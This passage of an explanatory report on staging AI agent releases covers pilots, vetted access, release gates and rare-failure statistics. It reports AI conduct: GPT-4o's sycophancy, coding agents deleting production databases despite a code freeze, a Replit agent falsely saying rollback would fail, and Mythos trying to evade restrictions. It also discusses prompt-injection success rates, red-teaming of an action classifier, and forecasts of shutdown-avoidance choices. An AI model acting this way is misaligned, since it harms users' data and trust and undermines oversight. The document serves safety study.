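Specialist security research remained necessary as use widened. In May 2026, during the beta, outside researchers reported two flaws that could expose data from connected services. In July, IANS's *Unpatched Claude for Chrome Flaw Could Give Attackers Access to Gmail, Calendar* (2026) described them as still unpatched.

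### The harder test and general availability

By general availability, Anthropic's three newest models withstood every attack in the test the company had first developed for the pilot, even without extra safeguards. The test could no longer show which of them was safest, so Anthropic replaced it with one that uses stronger attacks from professional red teamers.

Without safeguards, 17.6% of the attacks that reached Opus 4.5 on the new test succeeded, compared with 3.8% for the newer Opus 5. With all current safeguards, none succeeded against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. Anthropic checked those successes by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

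The results for Opus 4.5 cast doubt on the earlier figures. In November 2025, only 1.4% of attacks succeeded against this model with the improved safeguards. In the new test, 16.7% succeeded against it with the strongest safeguards available that November. The tests differ in more than the attacks, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable. But the safeguards stopped more than four-fifths of the otherwise successful attacks in the first test and hardly any in the second, so they seem to have worked mainly against techniques Anthropic already knew. When the company opened the extension to all paid plans in December, its users were probably much more exposed to a skilled attacker than the 1.4% figure implied. The 0% rates from the newest test could be misleading in the same way.

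General availability also brought the largest increase in autonomy. Claude can now work through a task without stopping for approval, while a classifier compares each action with the user's request and blocks those that don't match. Financial sites, which the pilot blocked, now require permission.

The rules on purchases are less clear. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists purchases among the actions that Claude may never take, whatever the user allows. But according to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, Claude asks before making one. One page may be out of date, but a user deciding whether to leave the agent alone with a shopping account needs to know which is right.

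The mechanism for automatic approval came from Claude Code, where it began as a research preview for Team subscribers, as Anthropic announced in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports early error rates for the classifier, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The misses usually occurred because the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as having the user's consent.

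Apollo Research later spent two weeks attacking the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened it, Apollo tested it again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Many pre-release evaluations are too short to include this kind of retest.

Much of the evidence for the browser agent's last new privilege therefore came from another product. Using this earlier work was sensible, but the effects of a browser agent's clicks may be harder to predict than those of the commands that coding agents mostly run. Anthropic included the classifier in its final browser tests, but those tests measured resistance to attackers and provide little evidence of how often the agent would misread an honest request.

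### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, after a trial with a small number of users went well. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had few of an agent's privileges, but the trial missed the problem for reasons that apply equally to agents.

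The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal, a score used in training to make some kinds of response more likely, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI then put the model through its usual review. Offline tests, which use prepared questions instead of live users, generally looked good. An A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of people on the old one, also looked good. An A/B test is much like a canary release, except that it measures user preferences instead of server errors.

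A few of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model to judge how it behaves, felt that this one was slightly off. Their concerns were about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before and was already researching emotional reliance, but its launch tests measured neither. The company gave its favourable numbers more weight than the testers' vague unease.

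OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it could see from feedback and internal monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

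A longer or larger trial of the same design might well have given the same answer, because it measured whether people liked the responses, and the fault was that the responses were too likeable. The training had used the same kind of feedback, so the trial was least able to detect the error that the training was likely to introduce. OpenAI also concluded that it had focused too much on short-term reactions. Someone may enjoy being told that quitting their job is a brilliant idea, give the response a thumbs-up, and regret quitting a month after that rating was recorded.

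An agent could pass a trial the same way. If one version asks before deleting files and another doesn't, users may prefer the second because it is faster, until it deletes something they need. Developers should therefore check separately for harms that users might enjoy or fail to notice, and treat users' approval as evidence only of usefulness.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to stop a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to expert testers. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch reviews. It also planned an opt-in alpha phase for some updates, in which users could give direct feedback before launch.

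Volunteers in an alpha can explain what bothers them, which a thumbs-down doesn't show. One of them might have reported that the new model agreed with everything, but they might also have enjoyed the flattery. OpenAI had also already overruled written doubts from the expert testers. The commitment to stop a launch on such evidence is probably more useful than the extra testers.

### What small groups find and miss

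Small groups of users are good at finding frequent faults. If 1,000 users each run ten tasks, a fault that affects one task in a hundred will appear about 100 times. Small groups are also good at finding needless refusals and confusing permissions, because these annoy people enough to complain. Employees may miss such problems because they already know how the product is supposed to work.

A small preview is less likely to catch rare faults. If a fault occurs in one task in a million, those 10,000 tasks have only about a 1% chance of including it, yet a product that runs ten million tasks a day would produce about ten cases daily. Users also can't report faults they don't notice. They may never complain about an agent that quietly shares one unnecessary document, so a preview needs monitoring as well as a feedback button.

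A preview can end before slow harms appear. Some of these harms come from changes in users' behavior. In Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, people became less vigilant within a single session. A two-week preview would mostly capture the behavior of people who are still curious and careful, so the developer would overestimate how closely later users will supervise the agent.

Determined attackers may ignore a limited preview and wait until the product has enough users to be worth the effort. A preview without incidents may only mean that nobody has attacked the product yet, so red teams have to simulate these attacks.

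Early volunteers also differ from later users. The first Claude in Chrome users had chosen an expensive plan, joined a waitlist for an experimental product and said they were comfortable with it. Anthropic had asked people with sensitive setups to stay out. This protected them, but Anthropic couldn't learn from the pilot how the extension would behave on a hospital administrator's computer, or with someone who had never heard of prompt injection. A developer can partly correct for this by inviting less experienced people into later batches and analysing their results separately, and can keep stricter settings for groups it has not yet studied. On Enterprise plans, for example, Claude in Chrome is off by default, and administrators who turn it on can limit it to approved sites.

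## Pilots in organisations and access for vetted partners

In a pilot, an organisation tries an AI system on its real work, with limits and a review date. A pilot can show how an agent handles shared accounts, old records and approval rules, which a preview for individual volunteers mostly can't. It can also harm people who never agreed to take part, such as the organisation's customers.

Developers have also used vetted access for their most capable models, admitting only organisations or people whose identity and purpose have been checked. Vetting controls who may use the agent, while a pilot's limits control what it may do.

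### A ladder of privileges

A cautious organisation gives an agent privileges in stages. Suppose a company's accounts department wants the assistant with the mailbox and the payment card to handle about 400 supplier invoices a month. The department could run a pilot in four stages.

| Rung | What the assistant may do | What the company records | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Observe and propose | Study copies of last quarter's invoices and propose payments | Each proposal, beside what staff actually paid | The pilot's manager, with nothing to undo |
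| 2. Read real data | Open the live invoice mailbox and supplier records, but change and send nothing | Every message and file it opens, and every correction a clerk makes | IT staff, by revoking its login |
| 3. Act with approval | Prepare real payments, which a clerk releases one at a time | Who approved or rejected each payment, what they saw and how long they took | Any clerk, by refusing a payment; the head of finance, by suspending the pilot |
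| 4. Act alone within limits | Pay known suppliers up to $500 per invoice and $5,000 per day | Every payment and blocked attempt, with a weekly audit of a sample | The payment system, when a limit is reached; anyone in the department, with a stop button |

The first stage takes little effort because the department already knows the right answers. The second is riskier than it looks because invoices come from strangers and may contain prompt injections. If the assistant could also open web addresses, an injection might make it leak what it reads, so the company should block its connections to outside systems.

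On the third rung, the danger is that clerks stop reading what they approve, as the testers in Anthropic's study of dangerous commands did. The company could occasionally insert a false invoice to check whether anyone rejects it. The payment system should also enforce the approval. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes models trained to follow a confirmation policy that a developer can write for its own product. Such a policy is useful but depends on the model asking for confirmation, whereas a bank that requires a clerk's signature will refuse an unsigned payment even if the model doesn't ask.

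If the assistant goes wrong overnight, the limits on the fourth rung prevent it from spending more than $5,000 before staff return. Payments to new bank details should stay on the third rung, since fraudsters often pose as a supplier whose account has changed.

How long each stage takes depends on how much work the assistant handles in it. If the assistant handles 400 invoices in a month without a mistake, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate for similar invoices is below about 0.75%. That could still mean three wrong payments a month. A one-month pilot would also miss the unusual invoices that arrive at the end of the financial year.

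An IT department could use the same stages. The agent would start with old support tickets, move on to live logs, then reset passwords with approval, and finally reset them without it. Not every action needs to reach the last stage. An agent that resets passwords by itself could still need a person's approval to delete a database, however long it has worked without an error.

### Two deleted databases

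In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose tools write software from a user's description. The agent deleted live records from the production database despite an instruction to change nothing (a code freeze). Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told Lemkin a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data manually, and suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

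Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and developed a "planning-only" mode that lets users work with the agent without risking live code.

Planning-only mode is essentially the first rung, and Lemkin's agent had skipped it. It had also skipped the third, since it could delete live records without anyone's approval. The code freeze didn't help because it was only an instruction, and the agent still had enough access to violate it.

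PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database in April 2026 while using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it found that its credentials did not match. It tried to fix the problem without asking for help, by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

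That command erased the production database and the backups stored with it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that PocketOS lost months of data and was down for 30 hours. The founder, Jer Crane, blamed both the agent and Railway's design, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*.

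PocketOS had also skipped the third rung. The task belonged in staging, but as TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* points out, the agent had production-level access. Nobody had to approve the deletion, and it took nine seconds, too little time for a person watching the screen to step in. For actions this fast, the company has to set up safeguards beforehand, with separate credentials for staging, a delay before deletions take effect, and backups that the agent cannot reach.

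Lemkin and Crane made their losses public, but other companies may keep similar ones quiet, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often agents cause such losses. They are better evidence about the causes. In both, the agent had access that its task did not require, and that access made its mistake serious.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give organisations that maintain important software early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, so Anthropic decided not to release it generally. Partners could use it only for cybersecurity.

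Anthropic monitored this use with classifiers that looked for three kinds of request. The first kind, such as developing a computer worm, is almost never innocent. The second, such as writing code to exploit a flaw, has some legitimate uses but could do great harm. The third, such as looking for vulnerabilities, is usually legitimate. The company blocked none of them because it wanted trusted defenders to work freely. It planned to block the first kind, and in many or most cases the second, in general releases of models with strong hacking skills.

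Anthropic also urged its partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse. It had seen the model misbehave in internal use, and vetting the partners did little to protect against an agent that exceeds its instructions.

The programme's main aim was to let defenders fix flaws before attackers had similar models, though Anthropic also meant to use what it learned in later releases. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22 about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. At a partner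 bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account.

Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical. By May, outside security firms and Anthropic had checked 1,752 of these. About 91% of the checked flaws were real, and 62% were both real and as severe as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high or critical flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75.

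The model found flaws faster than people could fix them. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Early access helps defenders less if they are still working through the backlog when everyone else gets similar models.

The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since attackers could use them, and it promised to publish more once patches were widespread. Until then, outsiders cannot check most of the 10,000 flaws. Schneier also rejected the common view that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do. The Mozilla comparison is some evidence for that view, but the two searches may have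 differed in effort as well as in the model.

The May update reports the number of flaws but not how often the model took unwanted actions on partners' systems. It is therefore much better evidence of the model's usefulness than of its safety with broad privileges.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200. Each had to meet Anthropic's security criteria (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). The new partners came from more than 15 countries and sectors such as energy, water and healthcare (The Decoder, *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*). The EU's cybersecurity agency was reportedly due to get access too, but was still negotiating the terms.

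### What a pilot without incidents shows

Anthropic said that small pilots of Mythos Preview with outside partners "did not surface any reports of serious alignment-related incidents", although its own staff had seen a few dozen significant ones.

The difference in scale could explain this. In Anthropic's internal monitoring, the model tried to get around restrictions in at most 0.01% of completions. Even at that upper limit, a pilot with 10,000 completions would have had about a 37% chance of containing no such attempt.

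Partners may also have missed incidents, and Anthropic's statement covers only what they reported. A model that quietly looked for a password and didn't find one would probably have gone unreported. Partners may have given the model fewer privileges than Anthropic's staff did, and so fewer chances to misbehave.

The lack of reports is some evidence that such failures were not common. If the model had regularly deleted partners' files or published their code, somebody would probably have complained. A developer could make a clean result more informative by publishing the number of sessions, the agent's privileges, and whether anyone searched the logs.

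### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI chose to admit many more people and automate more of the vetting. In February 2026 it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a few organisations. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Only about 40 organisations were then getting Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

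The programme has tiers. Approved users first get existing models that refuse fewer legitimate security requests. Those who provide further proof that they are defenders can apply for the highest tier, which in April included GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to help with more sensitive work, such as analysing compiled software for weaknesses without the source code. OpenAI started with a limited group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

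OpenAI may restrict access for customers whose data it does not retain, or who reach the model through another company's platform, because it then knows less about who is using the model and why. Checking someone's identity at the start is not enough if the developer can't see what they do afterwards.

The company wanted to learn about the benefits and risks of particular models and make them more resistant to jailbreaks. It reported that it had adjusted which requests its models refuse, and that Codex Security, a related tool, had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 critical or high-severity vulnerabilities. The April announcement gives no figures for misuse by verified users, which would most directly test whether the checks work.

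Trusted Access later became the system of rules for OpenAI Daybreak, the company's wider cybersecurity programme. OpenAI limits its use to defensive work on systems that the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. OpenAI assesses applicants on their identity, risk, intended use and ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. An organisation's administrator must then switch on access for each user or project, so the customer can also limit access.

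Daybreak has also become a first step in general releases. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, OpenAI slowed the launch of GPT-6 Astra for extra safety work, then released it first to a limited set of Daybreak organisations, with paying customers due to follow within days. That is too short a time to learn much from partners before the wider launch.

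The more lasting restriction is on what Astra may do. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that only a small group of testers kept access to the model's strongest hacking abilities. For everyone else, safeguards can interrupt suspicious actions. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may have to review a flagged action, while through the API the task stops. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would prevent some legitimate security work and that the safeguards might interrupt tasks unrelated to security.

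### The GPT-5.6 preview

On June 26, 2026, OpenAI began a preview of its GPT-5.6 models with around 20 companies, each approved by the US government. The companies could use the models through the API and Codex. OpenAI had expected a somewhat staggered release but not such severe limits, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

OpenAI wanted to know whether its safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their normal work without needless blocks and delays. The 20 approved companies could help answer the second question, but they could reveal little about misuse because the selection was meant to exclude anyone likely to attempt it. Red teamers had to supply the attacks, and OpenAI planned two more weeks of human testing (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

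During the preview, CAISI ran additional tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reports that the company expanded the preview worldwide shortly before general release on July 9. The restricted period lasted 13 days.

On the day of release, OpenAI reported that the flagship model's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. The company accepted that the safeguards would also block some harmless requests, and let users retry these on a less capable model. It also reported that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 in coding tests, though still rarely. OpenAI credited neither finding to the preview, so it is hard to tell what the 20 companies contributed.

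The choice of customers also did not affect OpenAI's own tests. The attack on Hugging Face, in which GPT-5.6 Sol took part, began to peak two days after the general release.

### Who chooses the partners

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview, according to a memo reported by The Information. In practice, OpenAI shared names and officials gave feedback. The request came out of conversations with two White House offices, responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy respectively, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

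Officials worried that the model could be misused. A source told Axios (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026) that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and it wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. There is a reasonable case for involving the government, since it may know things about foreign hackers that a company doesn't, and it has no sales to gain from giving a questionable customer access.

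OpenAI cooperated but objected to making this the default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from users, developers, companies and defenders who need them. It described the arrangement as a short-term step towards wider release while the government worked out a repeatable process. In April it had argued that deciding centrally "who gets to defend themselves" was neither practical nor appropriate. OpenAI had a commercial interest in selling the model widely, but its argument about defenders doesn't depend on that interest.

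Roytburg and Nolan quote two other critics. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach "effectively a backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, complained that it had no consistent rules. Without published criteria or a right of appeal, a company left off the list could not find out why or challenge the decision.

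A White House official disputed that it had approved anything, telling Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases. This matches the June 2 executive order, which makes the government's 30-day early access voluntary. But OpenAI was deciding whether to accept the request just after the government had shown what it could do to a competitor.

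On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including foreign nationals among its own employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from others at short notice, so it cut off everyone. The commerce secretary's letter cited the danger that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*.

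Anthropic understood that the order was a response to a jailbreak of Fable 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Testers had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases, but it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

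The legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as unprecedented. The department had long held that using software remotely, without receiving the code, was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to let it control such use. The firm saw a factual basis for the concern about foreign intelligence, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but the order covered every foreign national, whatever their country or purpose. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

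On June 26, the day the GPT-5.6 preview began, the department exempted "certain trusted partners" from its order for Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could then supply the model to a group of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The department withdrew the order on June 30, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

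Early access tends to go to large firms, regardless of who chooses the participants. The argument for this is that their software is widely used, and Anthropic expects fixes at Glasswing's partners to reduce the risk for billions of people. Large firms also have security teams that can handle a dangerous model and deal with what it finds. Anthropic offered organisations outside the programme a scanning tool based on its public models, and gave qualifying customers the instructions and software that its partners had developed.

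Smaller firms can argue that they face the same attackers with less capable tools, while their larger competitors get a head start. OpenAI's identity checks are fairer to smaller firms than a list of 20 names, but judging applicants partly by their ability to strengthen the wider ecosystem still favours big suppliers.

Choosing large partners also limits what the developer learns. Companies with security teams, separate test systems and reliable backups are the least likely to suffer what happened to PocketOS. If the early stages include only these companies, small firms without those protections will first use the system at general availability, when the developer has little evidence about how it behaves in companies like theirs.

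## Deciding when to widen access or roll back

When a pilot or preview ends, somebody has to decide whether to expand the system's users or privileges, leave them unchanged, or reduce them. The rules for that decision have to be set before the results come in, because a team that has spent months on a launch can usually find a reason to dismiss one disappointing number.

### What a gate needs

Before a stage begins, the developer should write down which results would justify wider access and which would end the stage early. For example, before letting the assistant with the mailbox and the payment card make payments without approval, the developer might require 30,000 pilot tasks without a wrong payment, a new red-team test of the version it plans to release, and a stop button that staff have tried.

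The developer also has to name who decides. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a process in which a Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation based on an internal report about the safeguards, and the company's leaders decide. This separates the people who assess the evidence from those who act on it, but the final decision stays with executives who also want the product to ship. More people should be able to stop a system than to let it proceed. An on-call engineer should be able to pause an agent without asking anyone, but restarting it should require the named decision-maker's approval.

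The evidence has to come from the stage that just finished, with the same version and the same privileges, and include proof that the safeguards were running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from its contractors for eleven months, until April 2026. A lack of alarms on that traffic would therefore not have shown that the safeguards worked.

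Finally, a gate needs conditions that hold back or reverse a release regardless of schedule. Anthropic applied such conditions to its own staff in the summer of 2026, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its old job.

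### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

Capability criteria cover what a system could do at its most effective. Behaviour criteria cover what it tends to do when nobody is attacking it, and safeguard criteria cover how well its protections hold under attack. OpenAI published results of all three kinds for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Kind of criterion | Example of a measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
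|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking challenges solved, out of 226, in a test by the security lab Irregular | 34 | 86 |
| Behaviour | Unauthorised transactions in workplace tests, with a policy on when to ask the user | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Safeguards | Chance that at least one of 15 prompt injections succeeds | 27.0% | 8.5% |

A developer shouldn't average these into one score. Astra misbehaved less than Sol but could do far more damage, so it needed stronger safeguards. The workplace tests were deliberately full of traps, so 4.3% is not the rate an ordinary user would see. Still, a developer should decide what rate on such a test is too high before giving an assistant a payment card.

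Capability criteria are getting harder to apply because models now score close to the maximum on many tests. In August 2026, Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased system, Model 2, than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). The problem had already appeared with Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had based its judgement of that model's research ability mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Such a survey is useful, but it makes a poor threshold because nobody can say in advance what answer should stop a release.

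When assessing behaviour, the developer should look at how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. Qi and colleagues recommend choosing measures that suit the setting and counting broken constraints and gaps in the record alongside successes. For example, an assistant that pays the right invoice using a password it found in someone's mailbox has completed the task but should still fail the gate.

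### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose each task fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* tasks in a row all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance at 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* tasks without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

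| Tasks without a failure | Failure rate could still be | Possible failures per day at ten million daily tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

A pilot that completes 30,000 tasks without a failure can't rule out a thousand failures a day after general release. The developer needs about three million tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure at least once, which would take more than eight years at 30,000 tasks a month.

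The rule of three also helps in interpreting developers' results. OpenAI had Astra redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI employees' records, with simulated tools. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 actions, or 0.063%, as serious, meaning that a reasonable user would not have expected them and would strongly object. It flagged none as part of a broader plan against the user's interests, but by the rule of three, the rate of such plans could still be as high as about one in 18,000 tasks.

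One failure raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*. A pilot with one failure can still support the same conclusion as 30,000 tasks without a failure, but it needs about 47,000 tasks to do so. If the developer fixes the fault, the count should strictly start again, because the fix has produced a new version.

All of this assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure. If monitoring catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

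It also assumes that the tasks are independent and resemble later use, and both assumptions are often wrong. If 50 people each give the assistant 600 tasks, the total is 30,000, but a fault that depends on how someone's mailbox is organised will affect all of that person's tasks or none of them. For that kind of fault, the sample is 50 people, and up to 6% of future users could be affected. Anthropic's first three break-ins were found in about 141,000 test runs, or about one in 47,000, but they were clustered in a similar way. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that all three involved a third party's test environment. Hundreds of thousands of extra runs in properly sealed environments would have revealed nothing about that danger.

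### How large the next stage can be

The same rule can set the size of the next stage. If *n* tasks have run without a failure and the next stage will contain *N* tasks, the developer should expect at most about 3*N*/*n* failures. To keep expected failures at or below a tolerated number *F*, the stage can have at most *n* × *F*/3 tasks.

After 30,000 tasks without a failure, a developer willing to risk one failure in the next stage can allow 10,000 more tasks. One willing to risk three can allow 30,000, and one willing to risk 30 can allow 300,000. Expanding tenfold after a clean stage means accepting up to about 30 failures, however large the earlier stage was. If every stage stayed clean, a developer that tolerated 30 failures per stage could reach a stage of ten million tasks in three steps, while one that tolerated three would need ten steps.

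The right number depends on how much harm a failure can do. If the payment system caps each payment at $500, then 30 wrong payments cost at most $15,000, and the developer could refund the users. The harm from sending a bank statement to a stranger has no such limit. A developer that wants to expand quickly can therefore reduce the harm from each failure, for instance by keeping human approval for messages to new recipients, instead of waiting for more evidence.

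Speed of detection also matters, because a developer that notices the first failure can stop the stage. The limit of 10,000 tasks, set by a tolerance of one failure, then applies only to the time it takes to notice a problem. The stage can run about 3,300 tasks a day if detection takes three days, or 240,000 a day with the same expected damage if it takes an hour. Better monitoring can therefore bring a launch forward more than a longer pilot can.

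### Attackers who keep trying

Attackers deliberately look for failures that ordinary users find only by accident, and they keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At a success rate of 0.3%, which Anthropic measured for Claude Fable 5 in its browser agent, an attacker has about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and about a 95% chance in 1,000. An attacker willing to target any account can send one message to each of 100,000 users and expect about 300 successes.

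Small differences between high scores matter a lot when an attacker can try repeatedly. In OpenAI's automated tests, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of prompt injections and Astra resisted 99.79%. At those rates, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once against Sol and a 19% chance against Astra.

A developer can also work backwards from the risk it will accept. To keep an attacker's chance below 5% over 100 attempts, each attempt must succeed less than about 0.05% of the time. Confirming a rate that low takes about 6,000 attempts without a single success, by the rule of three.

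Attempts on the same system are rarely independent, and assuming they are can make an estimate too high or too low. Astra's 8.5% over 15 attempts is an average across many scenarios. If every scenario were equally weak and the attempts were independent, the figure would grow to about 45% after 100 attempts. If attacks always succeeded quickly in 8.5% of the scenarios and never succeeded in the rest, it would stay at 8.5% however many attempts were made. The true figure is probably between these two, and a developer can find out by reporting each scenario separately.

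Real attackers also learn from each failure, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed than the formula predicts. The developer can partly control *k* by blocking a sender after several suspicious messages or patching the weakness after the first success. Both measures help less once an attacker has a copy of the system to practise on.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

The rule of three counts every passed test equally, but some come closer to failure than others. A request that produces a harmful answer once in a hundred tries will usually look safe if a tester tries it once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these near misses in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures across far more requests than they tested.

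For each test request, evaluators estimate the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. They can do this by sampling many answers or, for a specific answer, by reading its probability directly from the model. They then concentrate on the riskiest requests, because most of the danger at scale usually comes from those.

To make the forecast, Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as the request gets riskier. Among the riskiest requests, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. With a sample of 1,000 requests, they can measure how risky the worst one in 1,000 is and use the line to predict the worst one in 100,000.

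They tested the method by asking 2024 Claude models for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated requests per substance. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk of the riskiest request among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across their main tests of this kind, 72% of forecasts were within that range, but the average error was about 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they encourage a developer to proceed. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

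The method did better on questions about misaligned actions. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different sets of standing instructions and multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by five percentage points on average. They were off by 14 points in the cases that matter most for a gate, where the bad choice had never been the more likely one in the sample. A model may also act differently with real tools than its quiz answers suggest.

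The chance of at least one failure in a set of requests is 1 minus the product of each request's chance of not failing. The attacker's formula is the special case in which every attempt is equally likely to work. The experiments also showed that tiny risks from many requests can add up to a large one.

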